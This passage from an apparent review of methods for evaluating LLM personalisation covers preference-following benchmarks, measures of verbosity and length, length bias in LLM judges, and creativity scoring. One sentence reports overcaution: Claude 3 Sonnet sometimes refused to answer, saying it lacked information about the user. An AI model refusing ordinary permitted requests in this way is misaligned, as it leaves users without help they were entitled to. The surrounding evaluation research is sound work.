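| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of the reminder is more informative because it separates two failures that a single accuracy figure would combine. At ten turns, GPT-4o rarely followed the preference without the reminder but almost always did with it, so it could still find the preference. At 300 turns the reminder hardly helped, which suggests that GPT-4o could no longer find the preference.

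As a side effect, reminders and other prompting methods led models to make up preferences more often, and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user. Stating several preferences in one conversation made models follow the original one more often, even when another preference contradicted it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that stating several preferences makes the model pay more attention to all of them.

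PrefEval does not check whether recommendations are accurate, so a hotel that doesn't exist could pass if it sounds modern enough. PrefEval is still in use. *PGMem* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a memory system for assistants, with conversations from different users mixed together.

*Towards Natural Personalization* extends the idea to whole users. Its benchmark, RealPref, has 100 synthetic users, each with a biography, a history of life events and 13 preferences. Each user expresses ten of the preferences, and the model has to infer the other three. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. The conversations are up to 247,000 tokens long, and scores fell as they grew longer. Models also had difficulty with the unexpressed preferences.

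RealPref also separates preferences that rule out one option from preferences that allow only one, and the two need different marking. The distinction also applies to length. A medium-length answer could satisfy a user who says "I don't like long answers", but not one who says "I only read one-line answers".

The benchmark's results also cast doubt on multiple-choice tests. When a user dislikes something, the three wrong options all contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the preference. When the researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it suited the user, scores fell much closer to chance.

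In RealPref, a judge gives each written answer three scores from 1 to 5, for awareness of the preference, alignment with it and general quality. The awareness score is based on the assumption that a model that uses a preference will mention it. This is reasonable for preferences about hotels but awkward for preferences about style, because opening with "Since you prefer concise answers" makes the answer longer.

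### Preferences the model has to ask about

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can discover preferences the user hasn't hinted at by asking questions. One model plays the user, who answers truthfully but volunteers nothing. Each turn, the model under test asks one question and then writes a full answer to the user's original request. A judge checks whether this answer satisfies every hidden preference. The conversation ends in success as soon as an answer does, or in failure after ten turns without one. The paper reports the success rate and the average number of turns. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge.

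The benchmark has two personalised tasks, answering questions and summarising texts, and a simpler exercise in finding hidden information, the game of 20 Questions. In one case, a user who avoids spicy food asks for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then whether the user wanted fine dining or casual places, and learned of the preference with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B asked about the regional dishes of Maharashtra and didn't learn of the preference until its fifth question.

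Success depended heavily on the topic. With three hidden preferences, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions but only 20 to 50% on shopping. The most common mistakes were discovering a preference and later neglecting it, or applying it only in part, rather than failing to ask.

The researchers also tried a more forthcoming user, who could comment on each draft summary. With this user, GPT-4o-mini's success on patent summaries rose from 64% to 100%. Such a test usefully measures how well a model takes corrections, but taking corrections is much easier than finding out what to ask.

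Letting the model try again after every turn inflates the success rate. If each generic answer had an independent 10% chance of satisfying the judge, a model that learned nothing would still succeed in about 65% of ten-turn conversations. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true effect is probably smaller. A baseline that makes ten attempts without asking anything would measure it.

### Preferences that don't apply

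A model could get a perfect score on PrefEval by applying every preference every time. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows why that is undesirable, using the example of a user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat but needs a letter asking a court clerk for more time to file. The model should remember the preference but leave jokes and emojis out of the letter.

BenchPreS combines ten user profiles with 39 formal writing tasks, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to an official. Each profile contains about 150 facts about the user and five style preferences: a role to play, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold type, and a nickname. That makes 1,950 cases. Human annotators decided in advance whether each preference suited each task, and the researchers left out cases where people might reasonably disagree. A judge, DeepSeek-R1, checked whether the model had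 applied the preference.

Two rates summarise the results. The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied anyway, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that it applied. Yoon and colleagues also repeated the test with an added instruction to apply only preferences that suit the task:

| Model | Misapplied | Rightly applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Rightly applied, with instruction |
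|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% | 13% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 88% | 41% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 87% |

One model wrote a rental history from the perspective of a comedian, and another opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten models in the study could recall the preferences perfectly when asked, so poor memory did not cause these responses.

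Yoon and colleagues conclude that models differ in how much they use preferences overall, so those that apply more suitable preferences also apply more unsuitable ones. This describes Mistral 7B, the weakest model in the study, which applied few of either. It fits the four models in the table less well, because they applied suitable preferences at almost the same rate while their misapplication rates differed by a factor of two. The added instruction also cut Gemini's misapplications by 74 points and lowered its use of suitable preferences by only 4 points, so much of the problem may lie in how the default prompt presents the user's preferences. The judge disagreed with people on 11% of a sample of 300 verdicts, so misapplication rates of 13 or 14% may be partly due to its errors.

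Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, call the same ability rational preference utilisation. Their benchmark, RPEval, gives each pair of a preference and a request one of three labels. "Ignore" means that the preference is irrelevant, as when a user who likes music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to. "Support", the middle option, means that the model should offer suggestions that fit the preference alongside general ones. "Dominate" means that everything in the answer should fit the preference.

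GPT-4.1 generated the everyday requests and then invented preferences to match each label, and people checked the final test set of 953 cases. Models had to choose the right label for each, with an explicit reminder to consider whether the preference applied:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
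| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

Random guessing would score 33%, so three of the four models did worse than chance at recognising an irrelevant preference. With several preferences at once, people labelled all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time. The evidence is mixed for Feng and colleagues' claim that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest.

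The models' written answers had the same fault. A judge rated the severity of several kinds of error in each answer, and its ratings agreed closely with those of human raters (a weighted kappa of 0.87). The models rarely overlooked a relevant preference. Far more often, they offered only suggestions that fit the preference when the user would have welcomed others, or padded a general answer with personal suggestions.

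A reminder helped a great deal in BenchPreS, but models given one in RPEval still did badly. The two benchmarks differ in their cases as well as the models they tested. Emojis are clearly out of place in a letter to a court, while even people mislabelled 14% of RPEval's irrelevant preferences. An evaluator who includes only obvious cases will probably overestimate how well a simple instruction works.

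### A checklist for the test set

Before running a test of preferences for style, an evaluator can check the following:

- Each question leaves room for the trait. "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" can't test concision, because models answer it briefly anyway. Running the non-personalised baseline first will reveal such questions. It is best to use several models for this, since removing the questions that one model passes by default makes the test unfairly hard for that model.
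- Opposite traits appear on the same question. Suppose a response rates 3 on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 verbosity scale. It earns 3 points if the user wanted detail and 1 if the user wanted brevity, an average of 2, and any other length gives the same average. A model that ignores the user therefore gains nothing by writing more. The check also exposes weak scorers, such as the reward model in *CoSteer*, which rated identical answers about equally verbose and concise.
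- The same preference appears in several forms, such as in the prompt, many turns earlier and only by implication, so that the evaluator can tell a failure to notice the wish from a failure to carry it out.
- In some cases the right response ignores the preference. A user who likes one-line replies may ask for a complete packing list, and a user who likes playful prose may need a letter to a bank. These cases need their own score. If they make up a fifth of the test, a model that applies every preference blindly can still get 80% overall.

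## Scoring verbosity and concision

Evaluators can measure length in words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Words and characters are better for comparing systems, because models split text into tokens differently. Evaluators can also measure how much a response's length differs from the model's default, and check whether it breaks the user's stated length limit.

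Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with various word limits and with none. These are the average lengths for four of the models:

| Model | No limit | 50-word limit | 200-word limit | 1,000-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 107 | 280 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 185 | 504 |
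| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 190 | 881 |
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 190 | 732 |

Suppose a user asks for a concise answer and gets 150 words. That is 17% below Grok 4's default length and 66% below Kimi K3's. The word count shows that the user has the same amount to read either way, but the change from the default shows that Kimi K3 adapted far more to the request.

A ratio measures the change in length better than a difference does, because cutting 100 words is a proportionally much larger change for Grok 4 than for Kimi K3. With the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, halving the length scores -1 and doubling it scores +1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores -1.15 under the 200-word limit and +1.06 under the 1,000-word limit.

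All eight models wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much under the 1,000-word limit as with no limit. A generous limit seems to work partly as a target. A check for violations would miss this increase, because their average lengths stayed below every limit.

### Long without detail, short without being concise

These four invented answers to the question of why Earth has seasons show what a raw count misses:

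| Answer | Words | Relevant facts | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16 | 2 | Yes |
| Cut off | 16 | 0 | No |
| Detailed | 300 | 12 | Yes |
| Padded | 300 | 2 | Yes |

The cut-off answer might read "To understand why Earth has seasons, it helps first to look at the way its axis". By word count, it is just as concise as the short answer that explains the tilt. The padded answer also ties with the detailed one, although it gives no more information than the short answer that explains the tilt.

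Truncation is common when evaluators cap the output. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to critique images in a few dozen words and cut off every response at 200 tokens. Three models often hit the cap, and their critiques stopped mid-sentence in 21%, 38% and 92% of cases. The recorded lengths therefore understate how far these models exceeded the requested length. The researchers identified truncated critiques by checking for missing final punctuation, which any test of length can easily do.

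Padding is harder to detect, and some rating scales don't measure it. Under the guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor to HelpSteer, a response can get the top verbosity rating whether it is long because of repetition or because of insightful detail.

An evaluator can measure detail by listing the points that a full answer might make and counting how many appear. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used a judge to check answers for arguments that a professional debater had written for each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 31% of the listed arguments in answers of up to 100 words, 49% in answers of 300 to 500 words and 57% in answers of 700 to 1,000 words. Coverage grew much more slowly than length. Models that wrote similar amounts also covered similar shares of the arguments, so much of the apparent difference in thoroughness between models came from length.

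### Excess over a sufficient answer

Some questions have an obvious shortest good answer, which gives the evaluator a fixed point to measure from. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, used this idea to build YapBench. It has 304 prompts: 60 empty or vague messages such as "help", 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt they wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A response's YapScore is the number of characters beyond the baseline:

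$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\ L - B),$$

where $L$ is the length of the response and $B$ that of the baseline. If the baseline for the capital of Australia is "Canberra", the reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 29 characters too many. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median YapScores in the three categories. Medians keep one enormous reply from dominating, and equal weights keep the larger categories from counting more. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by about a factor of ten.

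By design, YapScore does not measure correctness. If a question asks for the capital of Australia, the wrong answer "Sydney" gets a perfect score of zero because it is shorter than "Canberra". An empty reply also scores zero, so YapScores need a separate check that the response answers the question.

YapBench also doesn't represent users with different preferences. Borisov and colleagues chose prompts for which nearly everyone would want a short reply, and revised or removed those that had no stable minimal answer. The benchmark therefore measures how wordy a model is by default. An evaluator could adapt it to measure preference following by running each prompt with and without a request for concision and comparing the scores. Open questions are harder to score, because people disagree about what a sufficient answer to "why does Earth have seasons?" includes.

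### Keeping to a stated limit

A user who gives a number removes most of the ambiguity. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". They first compute the relative deviation from the requested length,

$$LD = \frac{L_{\text{output}} - L_{\text{limit}}}{L_{\text{limit}}}.$$

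Averaging these deviations directly would be misleading, because one answer 50% too long and another 50% too short would average to zero. The Length Score avoids this by turning each deviation into a number from 0 to 100. For "equal to" it is

$$LS = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5\,LD} & \text{if } LD < 0,\\ 100\,e^{-2\,LD} & \text{if } LD \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

*Length Value Model* (2026) reuses the score and writes out the other two cases. An "at most" instruction is penalised only for excess and an "at least" instruction only for a shortfall. With a limit of 100 words, the scores are:

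| Response | Equal to 100 | At most 100 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 words | 37 | 100 | 37 |
| 120 words | 67 | 67 | 100 |

The formula penalizes a shortfall more than an equal excess because, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue, a reader can delete surplus text. But for someone who asked for brevity to save time, an excess is worse, since finding what to delete means reading everything. An evaluator could swap the constants 5 and 2 for such users.

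In *LIFEBench*, 23 of 26 models scored below 60 when asked for a length "equal to" a target, while 19 scored above 90 when asked for "at most" a target length. GPT-4o, for example, scored 49 and 97. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the gap reflects the scoring as much as the models. A one-word reply gets full marks for "at most 100 words", so a high score on that instruction is weak evidence that a model can control length.

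When texts must be the same length, a program can enforce it. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to summarise news articles in 10% of the original length. The best model's first drafts came within a tenth of that target 60% of the time, and the worst model's did so 7% of the time. A program then counted the words and prompted the model to revise, giving the size of the miss, up to 100 times. After these revisions, only 4 of 800 summaries still missed the target.

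### Length-controlled win rates

Counting can't show which of two answers is better, and judges who compare answers may be swayed by length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues introduced the best-known correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). At the time, the AlpacaEval benchmark used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own responses. They found that GPT-4 Turbo, which should win half of the comparisons with itself, won 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible and 22.9% when told to be concise.

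Their remedy starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{question}}\Big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$.

- The model term is the difference in general strength between model $m$ and the baseline $b$, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
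- The length term depends on the difference in length, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The function tanh levels off at 1 and -1, so the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length moves the judge.
- The question term allows for the fact that some questions suit one model better. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of question $x$ for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values measure how much this affects each model.

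After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all questions. This estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Suppose two models are equally strong, $\phi$ is 1 and one model's responses are always one standard deviation longer than the other's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, which gives the wordier model a raw win rate of 68%. Setting the term to zero lowers its win rate to 50%.

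The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's win-rate range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. But it could still be gamed by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were already good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the failures to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%.

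### When length is part of the request

Dubois and colleagues explicitly assume that the evaluator wants to compare models as if their answers had the same length. That makes sense for a trait such as creativity, where a method shouldn't win just because it writes more. But when a user has asked for brevity, controlling for length removes what the evaluator wanted to measure.

Suppose a judge is told that the user wants concise answers, and a personalised system wins 80% of comparisons by writing the same content as its baseline in half the words. The regression should attribute the whole advantage to the length term, because only length differs. Setting that term to zero lowers the win rate to 50%, the same score the system would get if it had not adapted to the user's preference.

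Mixing requests for brevity with requests for detail doesn't help, because their opposite effects cancel. $\phi$ is then near zero and the correction changes almost nothing, so a real bias towards long answers would be hard to distinguish from legitimate preferences.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method's regression needs both long and short responses from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. A model that follows a request for concision may write only short answers, which leaves little information for separating the effect of length from the effect of quality.

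A direction-aware version of the regression avoids the first two problems. Let $d$ be +1 if the user wants detail, -1 if the user wants concision and 0 if the user has no preference, and replace the length term with

$$(\alpha + \beta d)\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the judge's pull towards longer answers whatever the user wants, and $\beta$ is its response to the request. The evaluator sets only $\alpha$ to zero and keeps $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, $\beta = 1$ and two otherwise equal models whose answers differ by one standard deviation in length, the win rates are:

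| User wants | Response, compared with its opponent | Raw win rate | With $\alpha$ set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Longer | 74% | 68% |
| Concision | Shorter | 61% | 68% |
| Neither | Longer | 58% | 50% |

The system adapted equally well to requests for detail and for brevity, and its corrected figures for the two are equal. The raw figures make it look better at giving detail.

To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, the evaluator needs long and short answers to the same questions under both requests. The formula sets no lower or upper limit on length, so one-word replies still score higher under "concise", as do padded ones under "detail". The evaluator still has to check completeness and content first, as described earlier.

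Even $\alpha$ isn't entirely error. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* attributes the outcome of a comparison to two factors, the response's desirability (such as its correctness and consistency) and the amount of information it contains. Its experiments suggest that length affects verdicts through the amount of information. A judge given no stated preference could reasonably favour the longer answers in a test if they do give users more information.

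### Conflicting measurements of length bias

Three studies from 2026 give very different estimates of length bias. The lowest come from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), in which 21 judges compared pairs of ordinary responses in both orders. The pairs came from MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes define length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that length has become much less of a practical concern.

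*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) includes a test of whether judges favor longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions, averaging about 64 words, then expanded them to about 178 words with elaboration but no new facts. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik measures bias as the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. A judge that chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, the shorter in 16% and a tie in the rest would have a bias of +0.44.

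Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers down to about 40% of their length, to see whether judges recognise when a longer answer is more complete. All five judges in this study also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues:

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Bias towards expanded answers (Soumik) | Complete answer preferred to cut one (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 88% |
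| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | -0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | -0.12 | 100% |

In the study by Zarei and colleagues, four judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers enforced equal lengths, the gap shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57%.

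Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Both answers in each of Soumik's pairs contain the same facts, so a preference for the longer answer is a preference for elaboration. The other two studies use texts that differ in content. A longer summary may cover more of the article, and Zarei and colleagues had no human verdicts on which summaries were better. Their 74% therefore combines length bias with any real benefit of the extra words. The remaining 57% is unlikely to come from a single extra word, and could arise if one model's summaries were both slightly longer and slightly better.

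A judge can also be biased when the correlation is close to zero. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 60% of pairs. A perfect judge would pick the longer answer 40% of the time, so a judge that picks the longer answer half the time would look neutral while favouring length.

Definitions can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, though. Zarei and colleagues also report a correlation between length and verdict, which averages 0.25 before they equalise the lengths. Norman and colleagues report correlations of 0.010 and 0.002 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, which served as judges in both studies. Summarising one article is a narrower task than answering MT-Bench's questions, where correctness can matter more than length, but that hardly seems enough to account for the gap.

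The MT-Bench correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. Finding all 21 below 0.011 is a little surprising, although the judges read the same pairs, so their results aren't independent. One possible explanation is that each pair was judged in both orders. If the calculation reversed the length difference for the swapped pair but not the verdict, the two halves would nearly cancel. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. Norman and colleagues caution that they used a single set of judging instructions and that their result doesn't mean the problem is solved.

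Soumik's figures also have weaknesses. With 50 pairs, a bias of -0.12 means that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one, which chance could easily produce. The biases of +0.40 and +0.44 are too large for chance to easily produce. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, but they don't compare an answer with a padded version of itself.

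The length bias of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also changed with the judging setup, so an evaluator can't look up one fixed value for either model. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and a score on each of several criteria, and ran each comparison in both orders, GPT-4o's bias moved from -0.04 to +0.28 and Claude Sonnet 4's from -0.12 to +0.14.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in *EVALUESTEER*, where GPT-4o rewrote answers in contrasting styles and the judges had no information about the user. Five of the six judges and reward models leaned towards verbose answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones, the opposite of its result in Soumik's test.

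The cleanest definition uses pairs with a known right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Results for reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) allow a similar comparison on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Reward model | Correct answer is concise | Correct answer is verbose | Difference |
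|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | -7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | -11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | -13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | -25.0 |

DeBERTa, an older type of model, strongly favours longer answers. The other four models do better when the correct answer is the shorter one, so correcting all five for a bias toward long answers would make those four worse.

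On balance, the evidence suggests that length bias can be large and can favor either longer or shorter texts, depending on the judge, its instructions and the texts being scored. The near-zero correlations are hard to reconcile with the other results, so they don't justify skipping the check for length bias.

### A three-way reversal test

The most important test of preference following is whether the judge changes its verdict when the user's wish changes, and none of these definitions covers it. An evaluator can check this by showing the judge the same pair of answers three times: once for a user who wants a concise answer, once for a user who wants a verbose one, and once with no preference. The verdict should reverse between the first two.

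Both answers should be correct and complete, and the longer one should contain real detail, since even a user who likes long answers could reasonably reject padding. The judge should see each pair in both orders. Suppose 100 such pairs give these results:

| Verdict for "concise" | Verdict for "verbose" | Pairs | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Long | 68 | The judge follows the request |
| Long | Long | 28 | It prefers length regardless |
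| Short | Short | 2 | It prefers brevity regardless |
| Long | Short | 2 | It gets the request backwards |

The judge is right 70% of the time for users who want concision and 96% of the time for those who want detail. Despite its average accuracy of 83%, it would mark down systems that keep their answers short on request. The 26-point gap directly measures length bias, and equals the 28 pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer under both preferences minus the 2 in which it chose the shorter answer under both.

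The condition with no preference shows the judge's default. It has no right answer, so the evaluator shouldn't count it towards accuracy. It also helps test the direction-aware regression, which assumes that the judge's bias towards longer answers is the same under every request. Given the figures above, the regression predicts that the longer answer will win about 76% of the time when the user has no preference. A very different result, such as 50%, would mean that the bias depends on the request and that one value of $\alpha$ can't correct it.

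Two extra sets of pairs test whether a judge does more than estimate length. A judge that passes the reversal test but fails on these pairs is no more useful than a word counter. In the first set, the user wants a verbose answer, and a detailed answer is paired with a padded one of the same length. In the second, the user wants concision, and a concise answer is paired with an equally short fragment of a longer answer. The fragment should end at a full stop, as in Soumik's cut answers, so that the judge can't reject it for stopping mid-sentence.

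The test should also use the same prompt as the real evaluation. In the study by Ghate and colleagues, the best judges were right more than 99% of the time when they were given only the preferences that mattered for the pair. With a full profile of about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style, no judge exceeded 75%. A judge could therefore reverse its verdicts perfectly when "concise" is the only preference in the prompt, but miss the same word in a long profile.

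## Scoring creativity

Most definitions of creativity require a work to be new and to suit its purpose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) draw on two well-known definitions. Runco and Jaeger ask for originality and effectiveness, while Margaret Boden asks for novelty, surprise and value. Without the requirement to suit a purpose, random words would count as very creative, as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CreativityPrism*.

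For a factual question, a request for a "creative" answer is ambiguous. These invented answers to the question of why Earth has seasons all mention the tilt, but each is creative in a different way:

| What is new | Answer |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Earth leans as it circles the Sun, so each half of the planet basks for six months and sulks for the next six." |
| Framing | A postcard from Sydney to London: "It's December and I'm at the beach. Earth's tilt has tipped my half towards the Sun and yours away. In June we swap." |
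| Example | "Shine a torch straight down on a table and you get a small, bright circle. Tip the torch and the same light spreads into a dim oval. Earth's tilt does this to winter sunlight." |
| Content | "A shepherd called Ilo saw his shadow grow longer each autumn and worked out why: Earth is tilted, and his hillside was turning away from the Sun." |

The torch would help a pupil who finds the plain explanation hard to picture, but a user who wanted lively prose might find it flat. The shepherd suits a bedtime story, but another reader could take him for a historical figure, so evaluators also need to check invented content for accuracy. The test in *Amulet* asked only for answers that were as creative as possible, so we can't tell from its high scores for this trait which of these changes a method made. An evaluator can remove much of the ambiguity by naming the kind of creativity in both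 the request and the judge's instructions.

### Expert checklists

In the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from 1966, people do tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object. Their answers are scored for fluency (the number of ideas), flexibility (the number of kinds of idea), originality and elaboration (the amount of detail). *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) adapts these four measures to finished stories as the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

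Eight creative writing experts proposed criteria, which the researchers turned into 14 yes-or-no questions about matters such as pacing, the ending and the originality of the ideas. Ten other experts then used the questions to assess 48 stories. Twelve came from the *New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 from the same plots. Three experts read each story, and its score was the number of questions it passed.

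The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the questions on average, while the three models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. On single questions the experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more on total scores, with a correlation of 0.69. Nobody told the experts who had written each story, but they attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to AI, so their opinion of AI writing may have influenced some answers.

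Each story took an expert about half an hour to score and cost $20. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that the checklist reflects the taste of Western literary fiction and could penalise a story that deliberately leaves its ending open. When they tried the three models as judges, agreement with the experts was close to chance (average kappas between -0.01 and 0.04).

Later models do better on some of the questions. Hou and colleagues kept a question only if the experts' kappa reached 0.4 and a judge could replace an expert. They tested the second condition by leaving out one expert at a time and measuring whether the judge or the missing expert agreed more closely with the others, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, five of the 14 questions met both conditions. This is a clear improvement on 2023, but matching one expert isn't a high standard when the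 kappa between experts can be as low as 0.4.

### Pairs of texts

Another approach is to record which of two texts people prefer and check whether a judge picks the same one. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took the preferences from Reddit, where users post stories in answer to a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. The winner had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the winner needed a clear lead. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. That left 2,480 pairs for testing, plus 43,827 older ones for training reward models.

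*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents WritingPreferenceBench, which has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by 20 models, in eight genres that include poetry, fiction and advertising. Eleven raters, each with eight hours of training, scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative enough to publish. A pair counted only if at least two of three raters preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

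These are the best results on each benchmark, where guessing would score 50%:

| Scorer | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Reward model that gives only a score | 78% | 63% | 56% |
| Reward model that reasons first | 72–74% | 82% | 73% |

The LitBench reward models were trained on similar Reddit pairs, which probably explains much of their lead in the middle row. On WritingPreferenceBench, 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9% and four reward models that give only a score averaged 52.7%, both much lower than the best results. OpenAI's o3 scored 48% on the English pairs.

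There is little evidence for Ying and colleagues' conclusion that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. Only one of the three reward models that reason before judging reached 82%. The other two scored 57% and 63%, no better than the best reward model that doesn't reason. In LitBench, reasoning lowered accuracy.

Some other figures in *Beyond Correctness* should also be read with caution. Two reward models have identical scores in seven of the eight English genres and the same English average, which suggests a copying error. The paper stresses that accuracy ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres, but both figures are for Chinese poetry. Nearly all scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so the two figures probably represent 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

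The paper also describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and also describes them as matched for length, so its users should check the lengths too.

Neither benchmark isolates creativity. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. The raters in the other benchmark also considered style and emotional effect. Both benchmarks record what a group prefers, so they can't show whether a text suited a particular reader.

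### Ratings from a judge

A judge with a rubric can rate a single text on several criteria. Tutone and colleagues had 115 people rate 200 stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Reddit users wrote half the stories, and five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. Llama 3.3 70B then rated the same stories using the same definitions, one quality at a time so that its scores wouldn't influence one another.

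People gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that chance could explain. Llama gave all the models' stories a 5, so its scores couldn't be used to rank them. It gave the human stories an average of 4.90, and Kendall's tau between its ranking of them and people's was 0.23. Tau is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, Llama and people agreed on about 62% of pairs. Tau was 0.01 for surprise.

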